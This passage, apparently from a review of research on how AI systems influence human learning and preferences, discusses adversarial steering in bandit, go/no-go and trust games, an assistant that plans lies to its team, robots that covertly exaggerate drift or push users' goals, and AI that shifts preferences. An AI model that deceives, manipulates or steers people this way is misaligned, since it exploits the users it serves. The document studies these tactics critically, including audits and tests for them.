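The researchers then froze the network and trained a reinforcement-learning agent, the adversary, against it. The adversary controlled the rewards or the images on the screen, and received a reward when the simulated person behaved as the researchers had specified. Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on new participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In two of the three tasks, the network tracked each participant's choices and passed its state to the adversary, which could then time its moves to that person.

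| Task and adversary's goal | Limits on the adversary | People in the training data | New participants | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit: make people choose a target option | Exactly 25 rewards for each option | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target | 50%, assumed |
| Go/no-go: cause errors | 90% of trials must be "go" | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors with a random order |
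| Trust game, "MAX": earn as much as possible | Repays 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more | Random repayments, and FAIR |
| Trust game, "FAIR": equalise earnings | Same as MAX | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings | Random repayments, and MAX |

All these differences were significant at the 0.001 level.

### The two-armed bandit

Participants chose between two squares 100 times and, after each choice, saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It could not misreport the result or give one square more rewards than the other, so it could influence people only through the timing of rewards.

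In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where the person was unlikely to find them, which Dezfouli and colleagues call "burning" the rewards. It also rewarded the target less often to save rewards for later, and rewarded it more often when the person strayed. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just as they left it.

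Suppose a participant picks the target 70 times and finds 20 of its 25 rewards, and picks the other square 30 times and finds three of its 25. The target has rewarded 29 per cent of her picks and the other square 10 per cent. Her record is accurate but misleading, because the adversary placed the rewards according to what she was about to do. The steering is therefore manipulation under the working definition, since it depends on her being wrong about how the adversary behaves.

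An adversary has to be trained on the right model of the learner to steer it well. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. It drew 73.4 per cent of the algorithm's choices to the target, but only 58.1 per cent of the simulated human's. The adversary trained on human data drew only 55.2 per cent of Q-learning's choices. People evidently differ from this simple learner in ways that affect how they can be exploited.

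The 50 per cent baseline is what one might expect from equal rewards, not a measurement from a control group. A slight preference for one side of the screen could explain a few points of the difference, but is very unlikely to explain 20.

The steering may not have required a trained adversary. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) supplied the task and the human training data. It launched a competition to bias people's choices under the same limit of 25 rewards per option. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem wrote one entry by hand, which they describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). It rewarded the target option in a regular pattern, such as every third click, and broke off the pattern whenever the participant tried the other option. Its 262 participants chose the target 69.8 per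 cent of the time, almost exactly the figure for the trained adversary. The strongest rival entry, a schedule fixed in advance, came within about five percentage points. Much of the steering in this task therefore seems possible without reacting to the individual participant.

### Errors and trust

In the go/no-go task, participants press the space bar when they see a common "go" image and hold back when they see a rare "no-go" image. The adversary could only reorder the 350 trials, and it received no information about how the participant was doing. It put more of the no-go images towards the end, where people in the training data had made more mistakes, but didn't bunch them all together, which might have put people on their guard.

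This added 2.2 errors, or about 23 per cent. The researchers needed the random-order data to train the adversary, so they collected it first and did not randomly assign people to the random-order and adversarial groups. They also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors. If the adversary caused some people to reach that limit, the true effect is larger than the reported one. The result is about lapses of attention more than learning, and the adversary did not adapt to anyone during the session.

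The trust game has ten rounds. In each, the human "investor" receives 20 units and sends some amount $x$ to the "trustee", played here by the adversary. The experimenters triple this amount, and the trustee returns an amount $r$. The investor ends the round with $20 - x + r$ and the trustee with $3x - r$.

The MAX adversary started with high repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and repaid nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75 per cent to encourage them. The deceptive sender in the ultimatum game of Alon and colleagues used the same strategy. It had an explicit model of its victim's beliefs, whereas the MAX adversary had only a network that predicted investments.

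The FAIR adversary had the same tools but aimed to equalize the two players' total earnings. Their earnings in a round are equal when $r = 2x - 10$, so if the investment is 10, a repayment of 10 leaves each player with 20. If the investment is below 5, no repayment can make them equal. The adversary therefore also made generous repayments early on, to raise investments enough that it could balance the totals. Larger investments increase the sum available to both players, so this kind of steering can benefit the person being steered.

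### Auditing a reward schedule

A participant in the bandit task has no obvious way to tell that an adversary sets the rewards. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 workshop paper by George, Iyer and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a way for an auditor to find out. It models the bandit and go/no-go tasks with four-unit networks, which are small enough to map, and looks for *fixed points*, the values at which a network's preference settles if the same event keeps happening, such as choosing one option and getting no reward.

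According to one of the two versions of the paper's abstract, the adversary moved the bandit's no-reward fixed point from −0.24 to 1.11. If these are the log-odds of choosing the same option again, the probability rose from about 44 to 75 per cent, so people tended to repeat a choice even after a run of failures. This version also proposes an audit, in which an auditor would fit a small network to each user's log, calculate this fixed point, and flag users whose value had drifted outside the normal range.

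Both versions report this shift but differ on the wider pattern. The version with the audit describes a change to the whole map of fixed points. The other version by George and colleagues describes a selective change, in which the fixed points for rewarded choices in the bandit did not shift significantly.

The paper also claims that a person's fixed points beforehand predict her susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. If susceptibility here means the change from the starting value, much of this could be an artefact. Someone who starts high has less room to rise, and the slope would be −1 even if later values were unrelated to earlier ones.

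A flag would show that a user's choices had changed, but not why. Choices might drift in the same way whether a shop manipulated its discounts or began to stock better products. The auditor also needs data from comparable users whose rewards nobody has tampered with, which may be hard to find on a platform that personalises everything.

### An assistant that turns on its team

In *Learning to Lie* (2025), Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues studied an adversary that gives advice instead of rewards. Seventy-five university students, in 25 teams of three, answered 25 trivia questions per team with an AI assistant. The students first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and each divided 100 "influence points" among the three students and the assistant. The team's score was the total number of points given to those who were right. If every student gave the assistant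 40 points and each student 20, and only one student was right, the team would score 60 out of 300. If the assistant was also right, the team would score 180.

For the first ten rounds, the assistant did not attack, and was right 75 per cent of the time. For the next fifteen, it decided in each round whether to lie. When it lied, it sided with the student who had the best record so far, provided that this student was wrong. It planned its lies with one of two models of how teams allot influence. The first was a psychological model in which trust follows a Beta distribution:

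$$t \sim \text{Beta}(1 + w_s n_s,\ 1 + w_f n_f)$$

Here $n_s$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers the assistant has given, and the weights $w_s$ and $w_f$ set how strongly people react to each. With both weights at 1, eight right answers and two wrong ones give an average trust of 9/12, or 0.75. One more lie lowers it to 9/13, about 0.69. The attacker must therefore weigh the damage from each lie against the influence it will lose. The second model, a small neural network trained on earlier teams, predicted the allotment from the last five rounds.

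The neural-network attacker, which faced 13 teams, significantly lowered their average score per round (p < 0.01). The psychological attacker faced 12 teams, and the drop in their scores was not significant (p = 0.12), although the abstract describes both attacks as effective. The difference between the two attackers was significant (p < 0.05), which suggests that a better model of people makes an adversary more harmful.

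The size of the harm is harder to interpret because the baseline is the same teams' first ten rounds, when they had a fairly reliable assistant. Part of the drop in scores therefore comes from losing good advice. An assistant that started giving wrong answers at random would also have lowered the scores. A third group of teams with such an assistant could have shown how much the planning added to the harm.

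The students adapted by giving fewer points to the neural-network attacker's answers as the rounds went on, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came too late to prevent the harm. Teams did not learn to favour their best player or discount their worst. The attacker reacted to who had been right and wrong, but it never saw how many points the team had given it.

The researchers also replayed the games to several language models, which had to divide the points themselves. In the instructions, the researchers warned the models that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose, but the attack still lowered every model's score significantly. A general warning may therefore not be enough to protect people either.

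### What a two-sided test would need

In all these experiments with people, one side did most of the adapting. Participants learned from rewards or mistakes, but nobody had told them about the adversary, so, like the participants in the cursor experiments, they had little opportunity to act strategically. The adversaries had finished most or all of their training before the session began. They could respond to a participant within a fixed plan, but could not revise the plan if people realized they were being steered.

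A two-sided test could tell a random half of the participants about the adversary, let them face it over many sessions, and retrain it on their new behaviour. The results might be very different, because a participant who suspects manipulation can flip a coin before each choice. On average, she would then find 25 of the 50 rewards wherever the adversary put them, and choose each square equally often. She would give up almost no rewards by doing this, since the participants whom Shani-Narkiss and colleagues steered also averaged about 25. She might even do better by choosing the neglected square near the end, where their algorithm had to put its leftover rewards. A retrained adversary would then have to put them elsewhere.

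In the trust game, awareness could hurt both sides. An investor who expects nothing back in the tenth and last round will keep her 20 units. The adversary then gains nothing by repaying her in the ninth round, and if both sides apply the same reasoning to each earlier round, she never invests. Together they would earn 20 units a round instead of the 60 that full investment produces. Such a test could show whether real people would refuse to invest at all.

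The test would also need better controls. Some participants could play against a reward schedule that the adversary had produced for somebody else. If that schedule steered them just as well, the adversary's reactions to each individual would have added nothing. Higher stakes would matter too. Dezfouli and colleagues paid participants 40 cents, plus at most 50 cents in the bandit task and nothing extra for accuracy in the go/no-go task. Investors in the trust game had more at stake, since they could have earned two dollars by keeping everything. A person choosing a pension would have more reason to be suspicious and more time to check, although she might wait years for feedback.

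None of the experiments measured whether people's preferences changed. A bandit player who keeps choosing the left square probably thinks it pays more and wants money as much as before. The test suggested for opponent shaping, withdrawing the incentive, would be easy to run here. An experimenter could end the adversary's control, show participants that both squares now pay equally, and ask them to choose again immediately and a week later. If people who believed the odds were equal still favoured the left square, the cause would be a changed preference or a habit.

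## People who learn from the AI that assists them

The adversary in the bandit task decided which squares would give a reward, and so controlled what people learned about them. An assistant can use similar control to help people, and may need to, because they often ask for help before they know what they want. Someone organising a new desk may try several layouts before settling on one. A robot that takes the first layout as their favourite will learn the wrong preference.

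### Helping someone who doesn't yet know what she likes

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this as a repeated game between a person and an AI, with $N$ options, or arms. Each arm gives rewards drawn from its own fixed distribution, and neither player knows at the start which arm is best. Each round has three steps.

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and the rewards she received.
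2. The robot sees her suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward, which the robot doesn't see.

Both want to minimise the person's expected regret compared with always pulling the best arm:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm, and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the arm pulled in round $t$. The rewards stand for how much she enjoys each option. Her tastes never change in this game, so the robot influences only what she knows about them.

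If she already knew her tastes and only made occasional mistakes, the robot could pull the arm she had suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that her expected regret would stay below a fixed limit however long the game lasted. The same policy can fail if she is still learning. Suppose she knows that one arm pays 0.5 on average, and a new arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Her first try of the new arm has a 20 per cent chance of paying nothing. If that happens and she always picks the arm with the better average so far, she will never suggest the new arm again. The robot follows her suggestions, and she permanently loses 0.3 per round on average.

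The robot can fix this by pulling every arm occasionally, less and less often over time, and otherwise pulling the arm she has suggested most. Her average regret per round then falls to zero, as long as she suggests the arm with the best record so far more often than any other. The robot does the exploring for her, so she only has to judge past results correctly.

### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

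Better learners don't always get better results with an AI's help. Suppose one of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.2, and neither the person nor the AI knows which is which. One person follows *win-stay, lose-shift*, suggesting the last arm again if it paid and the other arm if it didn't. Working alone, she picks the better arm 80 per cent of the time and never improves.

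A second person keeps score, giving an arm a point when it pays out and the other arm a point when it doesn't. She suggests the arm with more points, or tosses a coin if they are level, but one time in ten she suggests the other arm by mistake. In the long run she suggests the better arm 90 per cent of the time.

With help, the first person does better in the early rounds. Each of her suggestions shows the robot whether the last pull paid, so after three pulls the robot knows all three results and can work out which arm the results favour. The second person's suggestions reveal less. If she suggests the left arm twice in a row, the robot can't be sure whether the second pull paid, or whether either suggestion was a slip. The table shows how often each person gets the better arm.

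| | Alone, round 4 | Alone, long run | With the best possible help, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Keeps score but slips | 82% | 90% | 82% |

The second person's slips average out over many rounds, so with help both eventually get the better arm almost every time.

Chan and colleagues prove that when rewards are either 0 or 1, a robot helping a win-stay, lose-shift player can match the lowest regret possible for someone who sees every reward. They also show that for the robot to pull a wrong arm with probability at most $f$, the person's suggestions must carry at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits of information about which arm is best. With $N = 16$ arms and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 2.6 bits.

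In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, a robot's help cut the win-stay, lose-shift player's regret from about 7.3 to 3.5. The best unassisted learner had a regret of 3.2. But if the robot wrongly assumed that the player already knew her tastes, her regret was about 2 higher than if she had played alone. The same mistake hurt four of the five kinds of learner. Robots trained to help one particular learner, which usually picks the best arm so far and occasionally a random one, also helped three others.

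None of these learners was a real person. The advantage of win-stay, lose-shift also depends on the robot being able to override a suggestion. If the person's choice always counts, she has to pull a poor arm to report a bad result. A strategic person might still choose her suggestions to inform the robot, just as some people use recommender systems in ways meant to train the algorithm.

### Planning over what a person will learn

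Chan's robot needs a model of how the person learns. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, estimate such a model from behaviour. They describe what a person currently believes or wants by a list of numbers, $\theta_H$. For someone learning to drive a robot arm, $\theta_H$ might include how strongly she thinks the arm drifts to one side. It changes according to a learning rule $f_L$:

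$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f_L\big(\theta_H^0,\ x^{0:t+1},\ u_H^{0:t}\big)$$

where $x$ stands for the states she has seen, including the arm's position, and $u_H$ for her commands.

Nobody can observe $\theta_H$ directly, so Tian and colleagues infer it from her commands. They assume that she is more likely to give a command the better it looks under her current $\theta_H$. They then train a neural network, with parameters $\phi$, to stand in for $f_L$, choosing the parameters and starting values that make the recorded commands most probable:

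$$\max_{\phi,\ \theta_H^0} \sum_{\text{recordings}} \sum_t \log P\big(u_H^t \mid x^t;\ \theta_H^t\big)$$

An exact calculation would require solving a new control problem for every candidate value of $\theta_H$ that the network produces. The researchers avoid this by assuming that the arm has linear dynamics and that her costs are quadratic, which gives a formula for her best command.

The robot then plans in a Markov decision process whose state is the pair $(x, \theta_H)$. The command that the arm carries out, $u$, is an equal blend of the person's command and the robot's. For teaching, the robot's reward is

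$$r_R = -\lVert\theta_H - \theta^*\rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H\rVert^2$$

where $\theta^*$ describes how the arm really moves. The first term penalises mistaken beliefs and the second penalises interference. The person in this model is a learning human who takes no account of what the robot might be doing to her commands.

Twelve people supplied data by steering a real robot arm with hand gestures in front of a webcam. Ten others then used the arm to trace a diamond through four targets. Software made the arm drift in one of two directions, and each participant faced one drift with teaching and the other without, for three runs of about a minute each. With teaching, people's commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones (p = 0.001), though they didn't feel that they performed better or understood the robot more. The robot could still alter commands during these runs, so the result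 doesn't show how well people would have steered once the teaching stopped.

The robot taught by exaggerating the drift at first. Suppose the true drift is 10 centimetres, the person expects none, and each attempt closes a fifth of the gap between the drift she expects and the drift she sees. After three ordinary attempts, she expects 4.9 centimetres. If the robot doubles the drift for those three attempts, she expects 9.8, and the robot can stop exaggerating. This works because she thinks the arm causes all of the drift. If she knew the robot was adding half of it, she would allow for that. The lesson therefore counts as manipulation under the working definition, although it gives her a more accurate belief than three ordinary attempts would.

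### Whether to insist, give way or fail on purpose

A robot that disagrees with someone about the goal also has to judge how likely that person is to switch. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues studied this in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), using a robot arm that people steered by joystick towards one of two bottles. Their model gives each user an *adaptability*, $\alpha$, which is the probability that she switches to the robot's goal after seeing it move towards a different goal from hers. The robot estimates $\alpha$ from her joystick movements.

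The robot gets 11 for reaching the bottle it favours and 10 for reaching the other, and loses 0.32 for each step on which it and the user disagree. If the user recognises the robot's goal straight away and the path is long, they disagree for $1/\alpha$ steps on average, where $\alpha$ is the user's adaptability. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, insisting is worthwhile only if the average loss, $0.32/\alpha$, is less than 1, the difference between the two rewards. The robot should therefore insist when adaptability is 0.75, because it loses 0.43 on average, but give way when adaptability is 0.25, because it would lose 1.28.

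In the experiment, 51 participants first said which bottle they wanted the robot to take, and the researchers then programmed the robot to favour the other one. Of the 16 people who used the adaptive robot, nine steered towards the robot's bottle in the third and last trial, and 12 did so at least once. Only two of the 17 people with an obedient robot ever changed bottles. Participants rated their trust in the adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5. This was not significantly different from the rating for the obedient robot, though with groups this small the study could have missed a modest difference. Trust in the adaptive robot was higher than trust in a third robot, which always went for the bottle it favoured. But the researchers had warned only the first two groups that the robot "has a mind of its own", so the lack of a warning may have lowered trust in the third robot.

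The two bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and one was better only in the robot's reward function, so the same program would have guided people towards either bottle. The result therefore shows that people will give way to a robot, but not that the robot taught them anything about the bottles.

In a second experiment, people did have something to learn. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a person and a robot clear a table together over three rounds. Their shared goal was to get as many objects as possible into the bins. The robot chose a row of the payoff table below, and the person then responded with the action she believed was best.

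| | Person clears cups | Also moves the bin | Also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot tries to pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first she doesn't know that the robot may knock over a bin or that it can't lift the far bottle when it is full, so she only clears cups. Each time the robot plays a row, she learns that row's true payoffs with probability 0.9. Staying idle for three rounds earns 6. On average, picking up the nearest bottle each time earns 6.78, and trying for both bottles earns $0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56$, so trying for both is the robot's best plan even though it fails in the first round.

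The researchers compared this robot with one that assumed a single lesson would teach people every row. The second robot picked up the nearest bottle first and then tried for both, but most people did not know they needed to empty the far one. With 60 participants, the robot that planned row by row scored 42 per cent more in one version of the experiment and 52 per cent more in another.

The robot's deliberate failure was not a trick, because it really couldn't lift a full bottle. The lesson would work just as well if the robot had announced it, which is not true of the exaggerated drift.

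### What Go players learned

People also learn from AI systems that have no model of them. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed about 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. For each move, they used the program Leela Zero to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with the program's choice. The average difference was 3.5 percentage points.

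The shortfall hardly changed in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory. It fell clearly after October 2017, when Leela Zero became freely available, and almost all the improvement was in the first 50 moves. Shin and colleagues argue that players could see only AlphaGo's moves in its published games, whereas the new tools let them try other moves, see how the program would reply and check its estimate of who was winning.

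Players also had more time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas by then, and they learned from Leela Zero, the same program used to evaluate their moves. Some of the measured progress could therefore come from players imitating that program. But professionals whose military service kept them from using the software did not improve, which suggests that access mattered. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes another study in which the gain levelled off at two percentage points in under two years and was considerably larger for younger players. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports more new ideas in the opening, as well as better moves, in games between 2018 and 2021, so players did not only copy. They wanted to win throughout, so these are changes in skill and belief.

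### A strategy that outlasted the machines

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would pass on what they had learned from an AI. The 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network whose links were worth between −50 and 400 points. Someone who always took the best immediate reward could score at most 2,000. The best route lost 50 points on each of the first three moves and then gained 400 on each of the other seven, for a total of 2,650.

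The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three players in the first generation were programs that had found the best strategy in under five minutes of training. From the second generation on, participants saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, copied them and then tried the network alone. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

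| | Groups that began with machines | Human-only groups |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the strategy in every later generation | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Had the strategy for a time | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Never found it | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only groups discovered the strategy. In the groups that began with machines, 90 per cent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. In each later generation, between 30 and 50 per cent of people described the strategy in their own words. Every network was also new to them, so many of them had understood a general rule.

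Participants accepted early losses because they had learned that doing so led to higher scores, which earned them more. Their moves alone could be mistaken for a taste for risk or loss acquired from the machines. The strategy spread because participants could see accurate scores and choose a good teacher. The researchers had also removed the roughly 9 per cent of networks in which taking immediate rewards beat a rule of seeking losses. With misleading scores, the same process could have spread a bad strategy.

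### When the AI learns people's mistakes back

The machines in that experiment had finished learning before anyone copied them. Many deployed systems instead train on data from people whom earlier versions have influenced. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied such loops in experiments with 1,401 participants. Interacting with a biased AI made people's judgements more biased, and significantly more so than interacting with other people did. Glickman and Sharot attribute this both to how AI systems tend to amplify bias and to how people perceive AI.

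A system can amplify a bias in the people it learns from. Suppose people label an ambiguous face "sad" 55 per cent of the time. A program rewarded for matching their labels does best by answering "sad" every time. If people then move a tenth of the way towards the program, they answer "sad" 59.5 per cent of the time. A program trained on these new labels will still answer "sad" every time, and the data will appear to support that answer more strongly.

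The Go players and Brinkmann's participants could check what they had learned against their wins or scores, but a chatbot user may have only her own impression of a conversation. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and others, in which flattering, overly agreeable replies increased people's trust in and dependence on an AI system and made them less willing to repair conflicts with others. If people choose their AI teacher by how much they like it, they are not especially likely to choose the best one.

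### Teaching and steering

Tian and colleagues also use their planner to change users' goals and preferences, though only in simulations. In one, a user wants to put an object in one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has room. In another, she moves the arm straight towards a cup, although approaching from above makes a successful grasp more likely. The researchers assume that the robot's goal or preference is better than the user's. The robot is rewarded for doing the task well and intervening little, but not for changing her mind. It still intervenes strongly at first because the planner predicts that she will change her mind and need less correction later, whereas a robot that treats her goal as fixed soon defers to her.

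The mathematics is the same as in the lesson about drift: $\theta_H$ is part of the state, and the robot predicts how it will change and plans to move it towards $\theta^*$. For the drift, $\theta^*$ is a fact that anyone can check with a ruler, but for a goal it is whatever the designer enters, which for Bob could just as easily be a taste for conspiracy videos. That the trays are full is also a fact, so the robot could point it out to the user and let her decide. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that her underlying aim may stay the same while only her immediate goal changes, and that a robot often won't represent the difference.

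*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) argues that a robot with information the person lacks should maximise its own reward function instead of hers, and guide her towards better ways of doing the task. This is reasonable if the two functions differ because she is mistaken about the task, but if they differ because the robot's owner wants something else, the robot would be steering her for the owner's benefit. A person's goals may also change without deliberate steering. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* discusses what the political theorist Langdon Winner called *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means available. For example, someone who keeps meeting resistance from a robot may come to want whatever it does easily.

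The difference between teaching and steering therefore has to come from outside the planner. It depends on whose interests the objective serves and whether the person has agreed to the influence and the method. The exaggerated drift served the learner's interests, but the method worked only if she was unaware of it. The people working with the adaptive robot knew that it might disobey them, but they had not agreed to let it change their choice of bottle.

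It is harder to get consent from someone who doesn't yet know what she likes, because she can't approve a result she can't foresee. She can still approve a procedure, such as letting the robot in the assistive bandit replace one suggestion in ten with something she has rarely tried, while she keeps the power to stop it.

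## One case of preference influence under different models of the person

Being able to stop an AI helps a person only if she does so. Whether she does depends on how far ahead she looks and how she values a future in which the AI has changed her. The example of Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist because of one conspiracy video, is useful for comparing these possibilities because it includes both his original values and his later ones.

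The game below adds one action and a few invented numbers to the published example. It lasts ten steps, and the AI maximises real-time reward. As in the version by Carroll and colleagues, natural Bob scores a step without conspiracy content at 10 and a step with it at −100, while influenced Bob scores a step without it at −100 and a step with it at 100. The added action is a block button. Before each step, Bob sees what the AI is about to show him and can press the button to block conspiracy content for the rest of the game, which loses him 50 points once. The AI's score includes this loss, since it is part of Bob's reward.

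Over ten steps, the AI earns 100 if it leaves Bob alone and 800 if it shows him the content throughout and he doesn't resist. If he blocks the content at the start, the AI earns $100 - 50 = 50$.

### Five versions of Bob

A Bob who is only a state can't press the button, so the AI influences him and earns 800.

A short-sighted Bob considers only the next step. Watching would be worth −100 to him, and blocking would be worth $10 - 50 = -40$, so he blocks.

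A far-sighted Bob considers all ten steps and can value them in two ways. If he judges them all by his present values, watching throughout is worth −1000 and blocking is worth 50, so he blocks. If he judges each step by the values he will hold at that step, watching throughout is worth 800, so he does not block.

If Bob is fully rational and has a fixed utility function, the content cannot change his preferences. He would score every exposure at −100, so the AI has no reason to show him the content and he has no reason to block it.

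An AI that knows Bob will block also has no reason to provoke him, because it earns 100 by leaving him alone and only 50 if he presses the button. The button can therefore protect him without his ever pressing it. This works at every step, because even at the last one, both versions of Bob who block would rather press the button than watch.

The AI earns the same 800 from the Bob who can't refuse as from the far-sighted Bob who could refuse but chooses not to.

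### A gentler route

Now suppose the AI also has milder videos. Natural Bob scores each one −20, and three in a row change him as much as one strong video does. The AI can show him three of these first and then strong videos for the remaining seven steps, for a total of $3 \times (-20) + 7 \times 100 = 640$.

The short-sighted Bob no longer blocks, because −20 is better than −40. By the fourth step he wants the content. The far-sighted Bob who judges by his present values still blocks, because he scores the whole sequence at $-60 - 700 = -760$.

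| Version of Bob | AI's best score with strong videos only | AI's best score with mild videos as well |
|---|---|---|
| Only a state | 800 | 800 |
| Short-sighted | 100 | 640 |
| Far-sighted, judges by present values | 100 | 100 |
| Far-sighted, counts each step as he will feel it | 800 | 800 |
| Fully rational, fixed utility | 100 | 100 |

Whether the mild videos manipulate the short-sighted Bob depends on why he is short-sighted. If he doesn't know where they lead, the AI succeeds because of his mistake, and a warning might make him block. If he knows but doesn't care about later steps, he is making no mistake and a warning would change nothing.

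Looking two steps ahead would protect him, because he would value watching at −40 and blocking at $20 - 50 = -30$, and so would block. But looking further ahead can remove this protection if he values each step by how he will feel about it at the time. He still blocks when he looks three steps ahead, but when he looks four ahead, he foresees the first step that he will enjoy, and watching is then worth 40 to him and blocking −10. Shirali's listener didn't have this problem when she planned further ahead, because her values stayed the same.

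The AI may also have to use one policy for many people in Bob's position whom it can't tell apart. Suppose nine in ten are far-sighted and block, and the tenth is short-sighted. With the mild videos, the AI averages $0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 640 = 109$ per person, more than the 100 it would get by leaving everyone alone. So it shows the videos, and nine in ten people lose 50 each by blocking them. A block button therefore protects people less when the AI can't tell who would use it.

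### Whose evaluation counts

Bob's ability to respond changes which kinds of influence are worth using, but the game doesn't determine whether he is right to block. Blocking the strong videos leaves him 1,050 better off than watching them if he judges by his present values, but 750 worse off if he judges by what he would feel at each step. Both versions of Bob understand the game perfectly and differ only in how they value it.

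Judging by a person's present values protects Bob, but it harms the man in a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man, called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. By his present values, he should welcome an AI that pushes him into poetry, although he would then score every step at −10. If he counted each step as he would feel it at the time, he would refuse. Present values may seem the safer standard, but only because most readers share Bob's present values.

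The figure of 800 also depends on treating natural Bob's −100 and influenced Bob's 100 as being on the same scale, so that one can offset the other. Carroll and colleagues point out that comparing a person's earlier and later selves in this way is as contested as comparing different people.

One of their proposals avoids the comparison by allowing an AI policy only if every version of the person that could arise rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Showing Bob the content throughout fails this test, because natural Bob objects. But influenced Bob objects just as strongly to the AI doing nothing, which he scores at −1000 over the ten steps. His objection doesn't count because the test uses inaction as its baseline, and choosing that baseline is a judgement about whose evaluation matters.

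Bob might also object to the change itself, however he would feel afterwards. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express this directly, because each reward function scores events, not the move from one reward function to another. The game could represent the objection as a value Bob places on staying as he is. If that value were more than 750, the far-sighted Bob who counts each step as he will feel it would block the strong videos.

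### Games in which evaluations change

Carroll and colleagues depart from the usual assumption of fixed preferences in a thought experiment based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players make soup together. The person shares in the team's score, which rises by 25 for each finished soup. She also gets a small extra reward of $\theta$ for each onion she puts in a pot and $1-\theta$ for each plate she delivers. In this model, she comes to like what she does, so each onion moves $\theta$ halfway towards 1 and each plate moves it halfway towards 0.

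A soup takes three onions and one plate, so someone who loves onions can enjoy up to 3 extra points per soup, while someone who loves plates can enjoy only 1. If a person starts by caring only about plates, a robot that maximises real-time reward may block her from the plates until she gives up and fetches onions for the sake of the score. After she has fetched three onions, $\theta$ is 0.875. A robot that maximises her initial reward has the opposite incentive and may stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot.

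Unlike the original Bob, this person acts, and the robot changes her tastes by changing which action is sensible for her. But she doesn't foresee that fetching onions will make her like it. If she did, she might wait longer for the plates.

Waldner and colleagues simulate a subtler change. Their artificial humans follow a fixed formula from prospect theory, but the formula measures each outcome $o$ from a reference point $r$, which can move:

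$$v(o,r) = \begin{cases} (o-r)^{0.88} & \text{if } o \ge r \\ -2.25\,(r-o)^{0.88} & \text{if } o < r \end{cases}$$

The factor of 2.25 is the extra weight on losses. The researchers test three rules for the reference point, which can follow the player's own past payoffs, the opponent's past payoffs, or the payoff the player expects from the game.

Under the first rule, each new reference point is 95 per cent of the old one plus 5 per cent of the latest payoff. Suppose a player starts with a reference point of 0 and then earns 3 in every round. At the start, a payoff of 2 would have counted as a gain, with a value of about 1.84. After 22 rounds, the reference point has risen above 2, so the same payoff counts as a loss.

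The rule for setting the reference point sometimes affected behaviour. In Battle of the Sexes, two players prefer different options but get nothing unless they choose the same one. When the learning human's reference point followed past payoffs, either its own or the opponent's, the human mostly chose the AI's preferred option. About one time in ten it chose its own, which earned it nothing. Waldner and colleagues suggest that both options seemed so far above the reference point that the human barely registered the difference between them. When the reference point followed expected payoffs, the human stopped choosing its own preferred option.

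Neither side had a clear advantage across the games. The learning human never beat the AI in Battle of the Sexes but did in one version of matching pennies. The results show only what follows from the formula and the learning rules.

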